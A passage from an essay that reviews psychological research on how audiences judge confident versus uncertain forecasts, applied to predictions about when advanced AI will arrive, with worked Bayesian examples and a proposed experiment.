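A listener who averages the possibilities gets 50% in all three cases. Under maxmin, a ticket that pays $100 on arrival is worth $50 after the exact answer and $30 after the range or the disagreement. The rule therefore distinguishes the exact answer from the range, but it treats disagreement the same as vagueness.

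People often treat conflict between sources differently from ambiguity. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared two sources who contradicted each other with two who agreed on something vague. Across three studies, people generally preferred the vague agreement and judged the conflicting sources less credible, although the information was equivalent and the sources were equally believable to begin with. For AI, the closest comparison would be two experts who both say "30 to 70%" and two who say "30%" and "70%". If Smithson's result carries over, people would prefer the first pair and find the second less credible, despite its exact figures.

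Smithson suggests two reasons why people prefer sources that agree on a range to sources that disagree. Disagreement makes people suspect that the sources aren't trustworthy. It also forces listeners to disagree with at least one source, while those who hear an agreed range can accept it and only have to tolerate the uncertainty.

People clearly preferred ambiguity to conflict for good outcomes, but split almost evenly for bad ones. They preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely. Their ratings of credibility didn't change in this way. So people who expect AI to harm them may be glad that experts disagree but also trust them less for it.

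As with the bags of chips, it may matter whether people compare the options directly. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describe an experiment that gave the chance of winning as either a range, such as 25–75%, or two conflicting figures, such as 25% and 75%. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that when people chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one, their attitudes to the two descriptions were indistinguishable. They showed an overwhelming aversion to conflicting figures only when choosing directly between a lottery described that way and one described by the equivalent range.

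In the experiments in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012), people combining conflicting beliefs gave extra weight to sources who expressed certainty. An expert who declares that advanced AI will definitely arrive by 2033 might therefore sway listeners more than an equally credible colleague who puts the chance at 40%.

### From bets to forecasters

People who dislike ambiguous bets don't necessarily dislike forecasters who report ambiguity. A patient can hate not knowing whether a treatment will work and still trust a doctor who admits the uncertainty, and might well trust the doctor more for doing so.

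In the urn experiments, people who choose the clear bet get known odds, because somebody has counted the balls. Choosing an expert who says 50% over one who says 30–70% doesn't make the arrival of advanced AI any easier to predict, and the exact figure helps listeners only if the expert has grounds for it. Listeners who penalise the expert for giving a range would have to be treating exactness as a sign of knowledge or blaming the expert for the state of the evidence. A preference for known odds in urn bets doesn't imply that they would do either. A proper test would keep the urn the same and vary how an adviser describes it. Experiments on advisers who give ranges come closer to this than the urn experiments do.

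Smithson's credibility ratings at least concern sources rather than bets, and they were lower for sources that disagreed than for sources that were vague. This could be a problem for AI forecasters who try to gain trust by being exact. If one says 2028 and another says 2040, the public can see that they disagree, whereas two wide ranges would overlap. But the ratings don't show whether people would trust a lone expert more for giving an exact figure or a range.

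Ambiguity aversion is also different from the need for closure. If the invented forecaster gives a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive by the end of 2033, and a listener accepts that figure, the ambiguity is gone, because the odds are as clear as those of a coin toss. But the listener still doesn't know whether advanced AI will arrive by then. That could satisfy someone who is averse to ambiguity, while someone with a strong need for closure would want a yes or no.

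The two may still have a common source. Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein (2020), in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, argue that an uncertain bet draws attention to unanswered questions, and that people avoid the bet when those questions are unpleasant to think about. A coin toss leaves open only how the coin will land, while a draw from Ellsberg's urn also leaves open what the urn contains. On this view, knowing the odds would relieve only some of the discomfort.

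Ambiguity-averse people and people with a high need for closure would favor different forecasts. An ambiguity-averse audience might push forecasters to say "50%" when they can support only "30 to 70%", but it would have no reason to prefer 95% to 50%, since both are exact. A flat statement that advanced AI will arrive by 2033 would appeal to both groups if they believed it.

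## Confidence taken as a sign of knowledge

Most people can't check an AI forecaster's reasoning, but they can tell how confident the forecaster sounds. The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker knows more. Listeners can use this rule even if uncertainty doesn't bother them.

The psychologists Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, named the heuristic and tested it in three experiments. College students compared two fictional financial advisors, who each stated the probability that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisors predicted the same direction for each stock, but the overconfident one's probabilities were 15 percentage points more extreme, such as 80% when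 the calibrated one said 65%. Both were right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks.

Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. Two thirds said they would rather hire him, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the second and third experiments, an advisor's confidence also affected how knowledgeable students thought he was. In the third, it also affected how many stocks students thought he had called correctly, although the true numbers were equal for each advisor.

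The students may have cared more about accuracy than this suggests. When a stock rose, a forecast of 80% was closer to the truth than one of 65%, so the overconfident advisor looked better than his rival on 18 stocks and worse on only six. To see the problem, students had to notice how badly he did on those six, and they had little reason to look closely because they apparently had no money at stake. The advisors also differed in both the probabilities they stated and how sure they seemed, which Gaertig and Simmons later separated.

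Confidence can also bring status. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues discuss 2012 research by Cameron Anderson and three co-authors on overconfidence in groups. People who wrongly believed they were more competent than others often got the treatment that competent people get. They spoke first, dominated the conversation and showed little deference, but rarely announced how sure they were. Anderson and his co-authors were studying this kind of overconfidence, called overplacement, so their results don't directly concern forecasters who give too narrow a range of dates. But they suggest that a forecaster can benefit from overconfidence without bluffing, because people who sincerely overrate themselves behave in ways that impress others.

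### When confidence is a good sign

Imagine 100 speakers, half of whom know their subject. Suppose that 80% of the knowledgeable speakers sound confident, and so do 40% of the rest. There are then 40 confident speakers who know the subject and 20 who don't, so a confident speaker is knowledgeable with probability 40/60, or 2/3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

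P(*K* | *C*) = P(*C* | *K*)P(*K*) / [P(*C* | *K*)P(*K*) + P(*C* | not *K*)P(not *K*)]

= (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 2/3

where *K* means that the speaker is knowledgeable and *C* that the speaker sounds confident. Of the 40 speakers who sound cautious, only 10 know the subject, which is 25%. A listener with nothing else to go on is right to prefer the confident speaker.

Confidence is a sign of knowledge only if knowledgeable people sound confident more often than others do. If half of all speakers are knowledgeable and 80% of both groups sound confident, a confident speaker still has a 1/2 chance of being knowledgeable, so listeners learn nothing from the confidence. If only 20% of knowledgeable speakers sound confident, compared with 40% of the rest, the chance falls to 1/3, and confidence is evidence against knowledge.

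AI timelines could well be a case of this last kind, because people who know the evidence also know how thin it is. Some listeners do seem to reason this way. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, but not when the context suggested that the answer was fairly certain. In the same experiments, advisors who made several predictions could seem more expert by being less confident on average, provided that their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. A forecaster who is sure about next year and openly unsure about 2035 might therefore seem more expert.

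Many listeners may not adjust much for how predictable a subject is. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) tested whether people care if an adviser's wording suits the type of uncertainty in the situation. Across five experiments, participants paid limited attention to whether it did.

Confidence and accuracy often go together in ordinary life, but Sah and colleagues note that the relationship can be weak and that some researchers have found none. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. People who were more confident in a specific judgment were more likely to be right, but those who were more confident in their abilities in general were more likely to be wrong. Judging headlines is very different from forecasting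 AI, but the result is a reason to give more weight to "I'm 90% sure of this" than to a forecaster's general self-assurance.

Listeners also seem to infer what a speaker knows from how confident the speaker sounds. Lohre (2020) found that people who expressed doubt about their own knowledge could seem less competent than people who said the situation was uncertain. When speakers expressed certainty, it made little difference whether they attributed it to themselves or to the situation. If confidence appealed to listeners only because of its tone, both kinds of doubt should have hurt speakers about equally.

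### When the confident speaker is wrong

Premise 3 of the argument is that confident forecasters suffer little for being wrong. The best-known evidence against it comes from experiments on witness credibility. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it. In one of the experiments, described in the magazine The Psychologist, participants compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

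Based on two further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people presume speakers are well calibrated until they learn otherwise. Once people can compare a speaker's confidence with the facts, they judge whether that confidence was justified. Tenney and colleagues describe a similar experiment with job applicants. Participants at first preferred an overconfident applicant to equally skilled but more modest ones, then passed over that applicant after learning that the applicant had exaggerated a crucial skill.

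Participants in the witness experiments were reading about imaginary people and had nothing to lose. Sah and colleagues therefore ran a test with prizes for accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They received advice from an advisor who, they believed, had seen full-length pictures, and could then revise their estimates. For the first five photographs, the advisor stated a level of confidence that averaged either 95% or 30%, and was either right every time or wrong every time. Participants saw the true weight after each photograph. After five more photographs, they rated the advisor's credibility (higher is better):

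| The advisor's first five answers | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| All wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped advisors a little if they were right and hurt them more if they were wrong. But their overconfidence was unusually easy to see. If errors are independent, a well-calibrated advisor who is 95% sure each time will be wrong five times in a row about once in three million attempts, compared with about one in six for an advisor who is 30% sure. The public rarely gets such clear evidence that an AI forecaster is overconfident.

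### When checking is difficult

In a second study, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could find out whether the advisor was right. Some received this information free, some never received it, and some could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket, which slightly reduced their chance of a prize. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advisor's answer, on average, from 0 (ignored the advice) to 1 (adopted it completely).

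| Information about the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Unavailable | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When the information was free, participants mostly followed advisors who had been right, and the difference in how much they followed confident and unconfident advisors could easily have been due to chance. When the information was unavailable or cost a ticket, they followed the confident advisor more, whether or not the advice was good.

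Participants who had no information about accuracy gave a confident advisor who was right a credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 from participants who had seen such an advisor be right, but they followed the advice just as closely. People who tell a pollster that they distrust confident AI predictions could likewise still be relying on them.

Participants also checked confident advisors less. When the information cost a ticket, 53% of those with an unconfident advisor bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore made people more likely to follow the advice and less likely to find out that it was bad.

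### How much one error should cost

The example with 100 speakers can show how far a listener's opinion of a speaker should fall after an error. Of the 60 confident speakers, 40 knew their subject. Suppose that those 40 are wrong 10% of the time and the other 20 are wrong 50% of the time. If each makes one prediction, 4 of the 40 and 10 of the 20 will be wrong. The probability that a confident speaker who has just made an error knows the subject is therefore 4/14, or about 29%, down from 2/3. A second error would reduce this to about 7%, assuming that the errors are independent.

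That is a heavy penalty, but it may not discourage bluffing. If someone who knows nothing about the subject sounds cautious, listeners will put the chance that they are knowledgeable at 25%. If they sound confident, they will be right half the time, and listeners will then put the chance at 36/46, or about 78%. When they are wrong, the estimate will drop to 29%, still slightly above 25%. With these numbers, a bluffer who makes a single prediction does better by sounding confident whether the prediction is right or wrong, even without competition from other forecasters.

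After an error in the witness experiment, though, listeners found the cautious witness more credible than the confident one. Such a strong reaction would be justified if they thought knowledgeable people were very rarely both confident and wrong. In the example, the speaker whose error is exposed falls below the cautious one if confident experts are wrong less than about 8% of the time. That seems a fair standard for a witness describing their own morning, but a strange one for someone predicting the next decade of AI. An audience that understands how hard AI is to predict should therefore forgive a confident forecaster's error more readily than a witness's, but it should also have given the forecaster's confidence less weight to begin with.

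### Confidence without a claim

In three studies published in 2013, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that confident members of a group gained status, and that even after others discovered some of them had been overconfident, those members had no less status than people who had judged themselves accurately. This seems to contradict the witness experiments. Tenney and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how people had expressed their confidence. The witnesses had said they were sure, while group members mostly showed it through their voice and posture.

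To test this, Tenney and colleagues asked participants to choose a partner for a task such as guessing emotions from photographs of faces, with a chance of a cash prize. Both candidates had already done a practice round. Some participants read the candidates' assessments of their own performance. The confident candidate thought he had done better than the vast majority of people, while the cautious one thought he was probably below average. Others watched videos of the candidates talking about subjects such as where they came from. The confident candidate stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly.

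Participants chose a partner, learned that the candidates had done equally badly in the practice round, and chose again. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different task, with female candidates, and with candidates who had scored about average and whom participants met in person. The table shows how many participants chose the confident candidate.

| Version of the experiment | Confidence stated in words: before results | After results | Confidence shown by manner: before results | After results |
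|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male candidates | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Male candidates, different task | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| Female candidates | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Male candidates, met in person | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

Candidates who had stated their confidence lost their advantage every time, while those who had only shown it kept almost all of theirs. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. The candidate in the video had said nothing about the practice round, so the results didn't contradict him. In another experiment, both candidates claimed after the results that they had never been confident about the task. Participants rated the confident candidate's believability at 3.63 out of 6 when he had only acted confident, and 2.33 when he had put his confidence in writing.

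Tenney and colleagues tested whether people forgive errors simply because they like a confident manner. Participants watched two candidates answer questions on a tablet, one nodding and moving fluidly and the other hesitating. Some believed the candidates were doing the practice round, and others that they were rating products online. After learning that both candidates had done badly in the practice round, 47% of the first group still chose the confident one, compared with 63% of the second. He behaved identically in both conditions, so he kept more support in the second because his confidence was not linked to the task he had failed.

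The protection was weaker in an experiment with 302 students who judged business advisors. When students watched with the sound off, and so couldn't tell which decisions the advisors were sure about, the confident advisor lost his lead after the results and was rated about the same as the cautious one. When students could hear which decision he was discussing, they tended to rate him below the cautious advisor. All these participants were judging strangers they had seen for a minute at most. People who have followed a forecaster for years may be better at telling a confident manner from a confident prediction.

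Vague words may protect a forecaster in a similar way. No particular date would contradict Altman's remark about the eve of the singularity, for example. This is an inference, since Tenney and colleagues didn't test vague predictions, although they do point out that indirect speech can also be deniable. If the inference is right, forecasters lose least by expressing confidence in the least informative way. Errors don't discredit a commanding manner because it isn't tied to a particular claim, and in Banerjee and colleagues' study it was general confidence that was associated with being wrong.

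### AGI and benchmarks

Premise 3 is therefore true of some predictions and false of others. Audiences can punish overconfidence, but only if the claim is checkable, the outcome arrives soon, and the audience connects the two. Sah and colleagues note that some predictions, such as those of political candidates and management consultants, are hard to assess because they are often too vague, too heavily qualified or take too long to come true.

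Predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, often have the same faults. Forecasters disagree about what would count as AGI, so one who said it would arrive by 2030 can later claim that it did, or that critics are using the wrong definition. Many of the dates are also years away. Until then, a listener who gave the confident forecaster a 2/3 chance of being knowledgeable sees no error that would lower that estimate, so the forecaster keeps the credibility gained by sounding confident. By the time the date arrives, the forecaster may have replaced it with a later one, and few people will remember the original or look it up.

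Musk's "by 2028 at the latest" is better than most such predictions in having a deadline only about two years away. Judging it still requires agreement on what it means for AI to surpass humans in every field. A forecaster who says AGI won't arrive before 2050 takes less short-term risk, since that prediction can fail early only if AGI arrives.

Predictions about benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do, are much easier to check. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 90% chance that some model will score at least 80% on a named public test by June. Anyone can look up the result in July, and there is little to argue about if the forecaster specified the version of the test and the tools the model could use. A forecaster can also make many such predictions in a year. If the forecaster gives twenty of them a 90% chance, about eighteen should come true. If only twelve do,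 the overconfidence is hard to deny.

Even then, somebody has to keep the record and show it to the audience. Most participants in Sah and colleagues' experiment never bought information priced at one lottery ticket, and searching through a forecaster's old interviews takes considerably more effort. A good record on benchmarks would also be only indirect evidence about AGI. It could show that events the invented forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, at least over a few months. But she might be excellent at predicting next year's test scores and still have no idea whether advanced AI will arrive by 2033.

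## Whether audiences penalise uncertainty itself

A forecaster can be unsure of a date without sounding hesitant if she says "there's a 50% chance that it happens by the end of 2033" rather than "I'm not sure, but maybe 2033". If listeners object only to the hesitation, premise 1 matters much less than it seems to. People could want a definite answer about AI and still think no worse of a forecaster who gives them a probability. Forecasters would then have to sound sure of what they say, but they wouldn't have to claim more certainty than they have.

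### Hesitant speakers and uncertain forecasts

Price and Stone's experiments couldn't show whether audiences penalise uncertainty itself, because they varied speaker confidence and stated uncertainty together. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons varied the two separately in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), a set of 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people recruited online predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. A different advisor helped with each prediction, and the advice was always good because the researchers based it on betting markets.

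Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes research on how people judge uncertain advice. To vary speaker confidence, the researchers had some advisors begin with "I am not sure". To vary stated uncertainty, they changed the forecast from a flat "The Chicago Cubs will win this game" to a probability, a range or a looser phrase. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

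Advisors who said they were not sure got lower ratings, but most uncertain forecasts did not. The table draws on results quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post about the research.

| Wording of the forecast | Rating compared with a definite forecast |
|---|---|
| A 57% chance that the Cubs will win | Higher |
| "About" a 57% chance that they will win | Higher |
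| "I am X% confident" that they will win | The same |
| They are "more likely" to win | No lower |
| The teams will score between 197 and 217 points | No lower |
| They "will probably win" | Lower |

Participants, who could earn more by predicting correctly, followed the uncertain advice as often as the definite advice. In two further studies, participants chose between two advisors. When one said flatly who would win and the other gave an approximate probability, more than four in five chose the one who gave the probability.

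One reason may be that a probability is more informative. "The Cubs will win" indicates only which team to back, while "a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" also indicates how close the game should be. Sports fans also know that nobody can be sure who will win an even game, so they may take a definite prediction as a sign that the advisor doesn't understand the subject.

The result for "probably" is harder to explain, because "more likely" is just as vague and did not hurt the advisor's ratings. Perhaps "probably" sounds like the advisor losing confidence halfway through the sentence. The personal wording "I am X% confident" also did not raise ratings the way a plain probability did. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) concerns a similar difference in statements of certainty. People may hear the personal version as a remark about the speaker rather than the event.

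### The preference for extreme advisors

Price and Stone's students preferred the financial advisor who said 80% to the one who said 65%, which seems to contradict these results. The difference can't be due to whether people chose between advisors or rated them, because Gaertig and Simmons found that uncertain advice held up well both ways. A better explanation is that Price and Stone compared two probabilities, while Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with definite advice. In a laboratory study by Gaertig and Simmons, the preference for uncertain advice was also stronger when the stated probability was higher, so people may like probabilities and prefer high ones.

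If audiences accept uncertainty but prefer higher probabilities, a forecaster gains nothing by declaring that advanced AI will arrive by 2033, but may gain by saying 80% when the evidence supports 50%. That is still overprecision, and listeners may find it harder to notice than in a flat prediction because a percentage looks like an admission of doubt.

Gaertig and Simmons's evidence supports the claim that advisors have no incentive to claim certainty, but not their broader conclusion that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. Their advisors' probabilities came from betting markets, so participants didn't face the kind of choice Price and Stone's students did, such as between an honest 57% and an exaggerated 80% for the same game.

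The results also suggest that the invented forecaster's 90% chance of advanced AI by the end of 2055 will appeal to listeners more than her 50% chance by the end of 2033, although both come from the same forecast and the earlier date is more useful to most people.

### Forecasts with a range

People can admire a forecaster's honesty and still ignore the forecast, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, measured how much people relied on advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made their own forecast and then saw one from a statistical model or a human advisor. In most studies, they chose which of the two to submit for a cash bonus. Some saw only a best guess, such as a total of 45 points in an American football game. Others saw the same guess with a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be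 between 30 and 60.

The interval made people more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of these. In the sports studies, the difference was usually about 3 percentage points. The table shows three of the larger studies. For COVID-19 deaths, the figures show how far participants moved towards the model's forecast, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

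| What participants forecast | Best guess only | With an interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total points in American football games | 30.4% chose the model's forecast | 33.1% |
| How many of 100 people preferred politics to sports, owned an iPad and so on | 34.8% chose the advisor's forecast | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) |
| US deaths from COVID-19 about three weeks ahead | 0.48 | 0.52 |

These gains are small, but there was no sign that stating uncertainty makes people stop listening, which is the usual worry. However, even the participants who saw no interval read that the number was a "best guess" or "best prediction", so the comparison was not between an interval and a claim to know the answer.

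An interval also made bad advice more persuasive. In one of the baseball studies, the advisor's forecasts were random numbers, yet adding an interval raised the share of choices in the advisor's favour from 31.1% to 35.4%. Another study compared good and random advice and found no sign that the interval helped one more than the other. An AI forecaster could therefore gain credibility by attaching a range to a guess, even if the range had no basis.

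Part of the effect seems to come from people finding out that their own guess is unreasonable. When participants' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths lay outside the model's interval, seeing the interval increased the weight they gave to the model from 0.49 to 0.56. When their forecasts lay inside it, seeing the interval reduced that weight from 0.43 to 0.37. The study of people's preferences had a similar pattern, although the drop for people whose guesses were inside the interval could have been due to chance. In most of the sports studies, people whose guesses were inside the interval still moved slightly towards the advice.

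That could matter for AI timelines because honest intervals are so wide. The invented forecaster gives an interval of 2028 to 2055, with a median of 2033. A reader who expects advanced AI in 2045 may feel free to keep that date, despite the earlier median, because it falls inside the interval. The forecast would do more to change the mind of someone who expected advanced AI next month or in 2150.

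### Trust in statistics and science

Studies of trust in official figures have found a similar result to Gaertig and Simmons's. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave people short texts containing a statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some readers saw only the estimate, others also saw a numerical range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

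The researchers pooled four such experiments, with 4,249 participants in all. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means about 71% of the readers who saw the number alone trusted it more than the average reader of the verbal statement did. For an effect of −0.15, the figure is 56%, close to the 50% expected if there were no effect.

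It is reasonable for people to lose some trust in a number when they learn that it is uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who hadn't realised unemployment figures were estimates had learned that they were. Forecasters have more reason to worry about people losing trust in the source, but giving a numerical range had almost no effect on that trust.

One text reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, the top figure being nearly 13 times the bottom one. The invented forecaster's interval, which in December 2026 runs from two to 29 years away, is about as wide in relative terms. Readers who saw both the estimate and the range trusted the number about as much as readers who saw only the estimate. Readers who saw only the range trusted the number less, but they did not trust the civil servants behind it any less.

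Vaguer hedges did no harm, but adding only the word "estimated" or "around" didn't make readers find the number any more uncertain. Readers could easily miss the "may" in a headline about superintelligence in the same way.

The team also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website. Some readers of an article about the labour market saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem a little more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average, and heads of AI companies may start with less trust.

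In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of people aged 70 to 80 with COVID-19 who needed hospital care. Giving a range of 10% to 34% around the estimate of 17% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12 points. The effects on trust in the number varied little between countries.

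Research on climate projections is, if anything, more favourable to stating uncertainty. According to Gaertig and Simmons, Joslyn and LeClerc found that people trusted projections of temperature or sea level more when scientists gave a 90% interval, and Howe and colleagues found similar effects in 2019. These projections look decades ahead, so they resemble AI timelines more closely than predictions about ball games do. But climate scientists base their intervals on well-tested physical models, and AI forecasters have nothing comparable.

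*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, is the broadest summary of the evidence. Stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect. The result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws.

People can react to uncertainty in opposite ways even when its average effect is zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a reanalysis of studies of environmental health risks, in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A forecaster who gives ranges may therefore get complaints without losing trust overall.

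Prior beliefs might explain some of these differences, but the evidence is mixed. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration, people who favoured immigration and people who opposed it reacted to uncertainty in the same way. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed that stating uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence agrees with what people already believe. If so, a forecast that advanced AI will arrive around 2028, given with a wide range, might lose more trust among people who already think it is imminent than among sceptics.

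### Disagreement and thin evidence

Audiences penalise forecasters little for saying how wide a range is, but seem to penalise them more for saying that experts disagree or that the evidence behind the range is poor. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) examined 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists. Disagreement never had a positive effect, while numerical ranges and probabilities had only positive effects or none. Counting results in this way can miss effects too small for a single experiment to detect, such as the slight loss of trust in numbers that van der Bles and colleagues found by pooling their experiments.

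In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) tested warnings about the quality of evidence. In the first of their three experiments, 1,942 people in the UK read that an estimated 8 out of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because data were lacking. These warnings lowered trust in the information by 0.24 and 0.28 standard deviations, and willingness to base decisions on it by 0.20 and 0.19. In the second experiment, a warning that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low" also reduced trust.

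Telling people that the evidence was of high quality had much less effect. Across the experiments, they generally trusted the information about as much as people who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence. So when a forecaster doesn't mention quality, the audience may assume that the evidence is good.

This creates a problem for honest AI forecasters. The invented forecaster can give her 80% interval without losing much trust. But she should also say that it rests on her own judgment and a short history of data, and that equally informed people would choose a different interval. Saying so might lower trust in the forecast by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A rival whose evidence is just as thin can publish the same interval, leave out the warning and keep that trust. It is reasonable to trust a forecast less when the evidence is poor, but only the forecaster who mentions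 the poor evidence loses trust for it.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that acknowledging gaps in scientific knowledge slightly improved credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations. Reporting disagreement didn't affect credibility, but it slightly worsened people's attitudes to the message's topic, by 0.12 standard deviations. Schneider and colleagues' participants may have reacted more strongly because the warning was about the one figure they had to judge.

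### Knowable answers and matters of chance

Fox and Ülkümen proposed in 2011 that people distinguish uncertainty about knowable facts from uncertainty about chance events. An audience could therefore see a range as a sign of ignorance when the answer is knowable, but as sensible when the outcome depends on chance.

This doesn't seem to explain why people prefer extreme advisors in some experiments and uncertain ones in others. Price and Stone's advisors were predicting stocks, which are about as unpredictable as ball games, and students still preferred the extreme one. Gaertig and Simmons found one of their larger effects when somebody already knew the answer. The 100 people had reported their preferences before anyone tried to guess them, and participants still followed the advisor more when he or she gave an interval.

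Kerr and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in a second experiment with 2,309 people in the UK. Some read that COVID-19 had killed an average of 555 people a day in the past week (range 439 to 698), and others read a forecast of 591 a day for the coming week (range 371 to 1,081). Participants saw the number either alone or with its range. In both cases they found the forecast more uncertain, but they trusted it and its source no less. Adding a range didn't detectably change trust in either number, but it also didn't make either number seem more uncertain, so many participants may have paid little attention to it. Because the researchers used real figures, the forecast also had a wider range, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

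The distinction could still matter for AI, because companies know things about their unreleased models that the public doesn't. Listeners might accept a wide range from an outside academic but suspect Altman of being evasive if he gave the same one. None of these experiments tested that, because participants had no reason to think the advisor or statistician was holding something back.

### From ball games to AI timelines

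The sports forecasts were for games at most a few days away, and the COVID-19 forecasts were for deaths one to three weeks ahead. In both cases everyone agreed on what would count as the answer. None of the experiments described here varied the confidence of a prediction about AI.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI predictions is that people rate speakers lower when they sound unsure of themselves. It agrees with earlier research on the confidence heuristic and doesn't depend on the audience understanding the subject. The finding that numerical ranges do little harm to trust in the source also has a good chance of carrying over, since it held for unemployment, migration, tiger numbers, climate and COVID-19.

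The *preference* for probabilities is a less safe guide to how people will respond to AI forecasts. Baseball fans have seen many favourites lose, so they have a feeling for what a 57% chance means, and a betting market supported that figure. Nobody has comparable experience with the arrival of advanced AI. A listener might reasonably ask where a figure of 50% by the end of 2033 comes from, and may not be impressed to hear that it is a considered judgment. The sports experiments are a much better guide to how people will respond to a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, which can draw on past results.

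The people giving the forecasts were also unlike public AI forecasters. Dries and colleagues note in their meta-analysis that most experiments used fictitious settings with no real communicator, and that the comparison group sometimes read a claim of certainty and sometimes a message that didn't mention uncertainty. This difference matters for AI timelines, where the alternative to a range is often someone like Musk saying "by 2028 at the latest". Only the experiments whose comparison group read a definite forecast, such as Gaertig and Simmons's from 2018, are directly relevant here.

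Participants in most of these experiments also judged a forecast only once, whereas AI forecasters face the same public for years and often have to revise their dates. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people heard about a COVID-19 vaccine from a government representative and later learned that it was less effective than stated. Trust in the representative generally fell, but less if the original message had conveyed uncertainty. A forecaster who gives a range of dates may therefore benefit little at first, but more when the forecast has to be revised.

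Researchers could easily adapt Gaertig and Simmons's design to AI. Participants would read one of four forecasts about advanced AI: that it will arrive by the end of 2033, that it has a 50% chance of doing so, that it has an 80% chance, or that it has a 50% chance, with an interval from 2028 to 2055. Half of the forecasters would begin with "I am not sure". If people react as they did to forecasts of ball games, the flat prediction should do no better than the 50% forecast. The gap between the 50% and 80% forecasts would matter most, because if people preferred the higher figure, forecasters would benefit from exaggerating even if audiences had no objection to uncertainty.

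## How competition among forecasters rewards overconfidence

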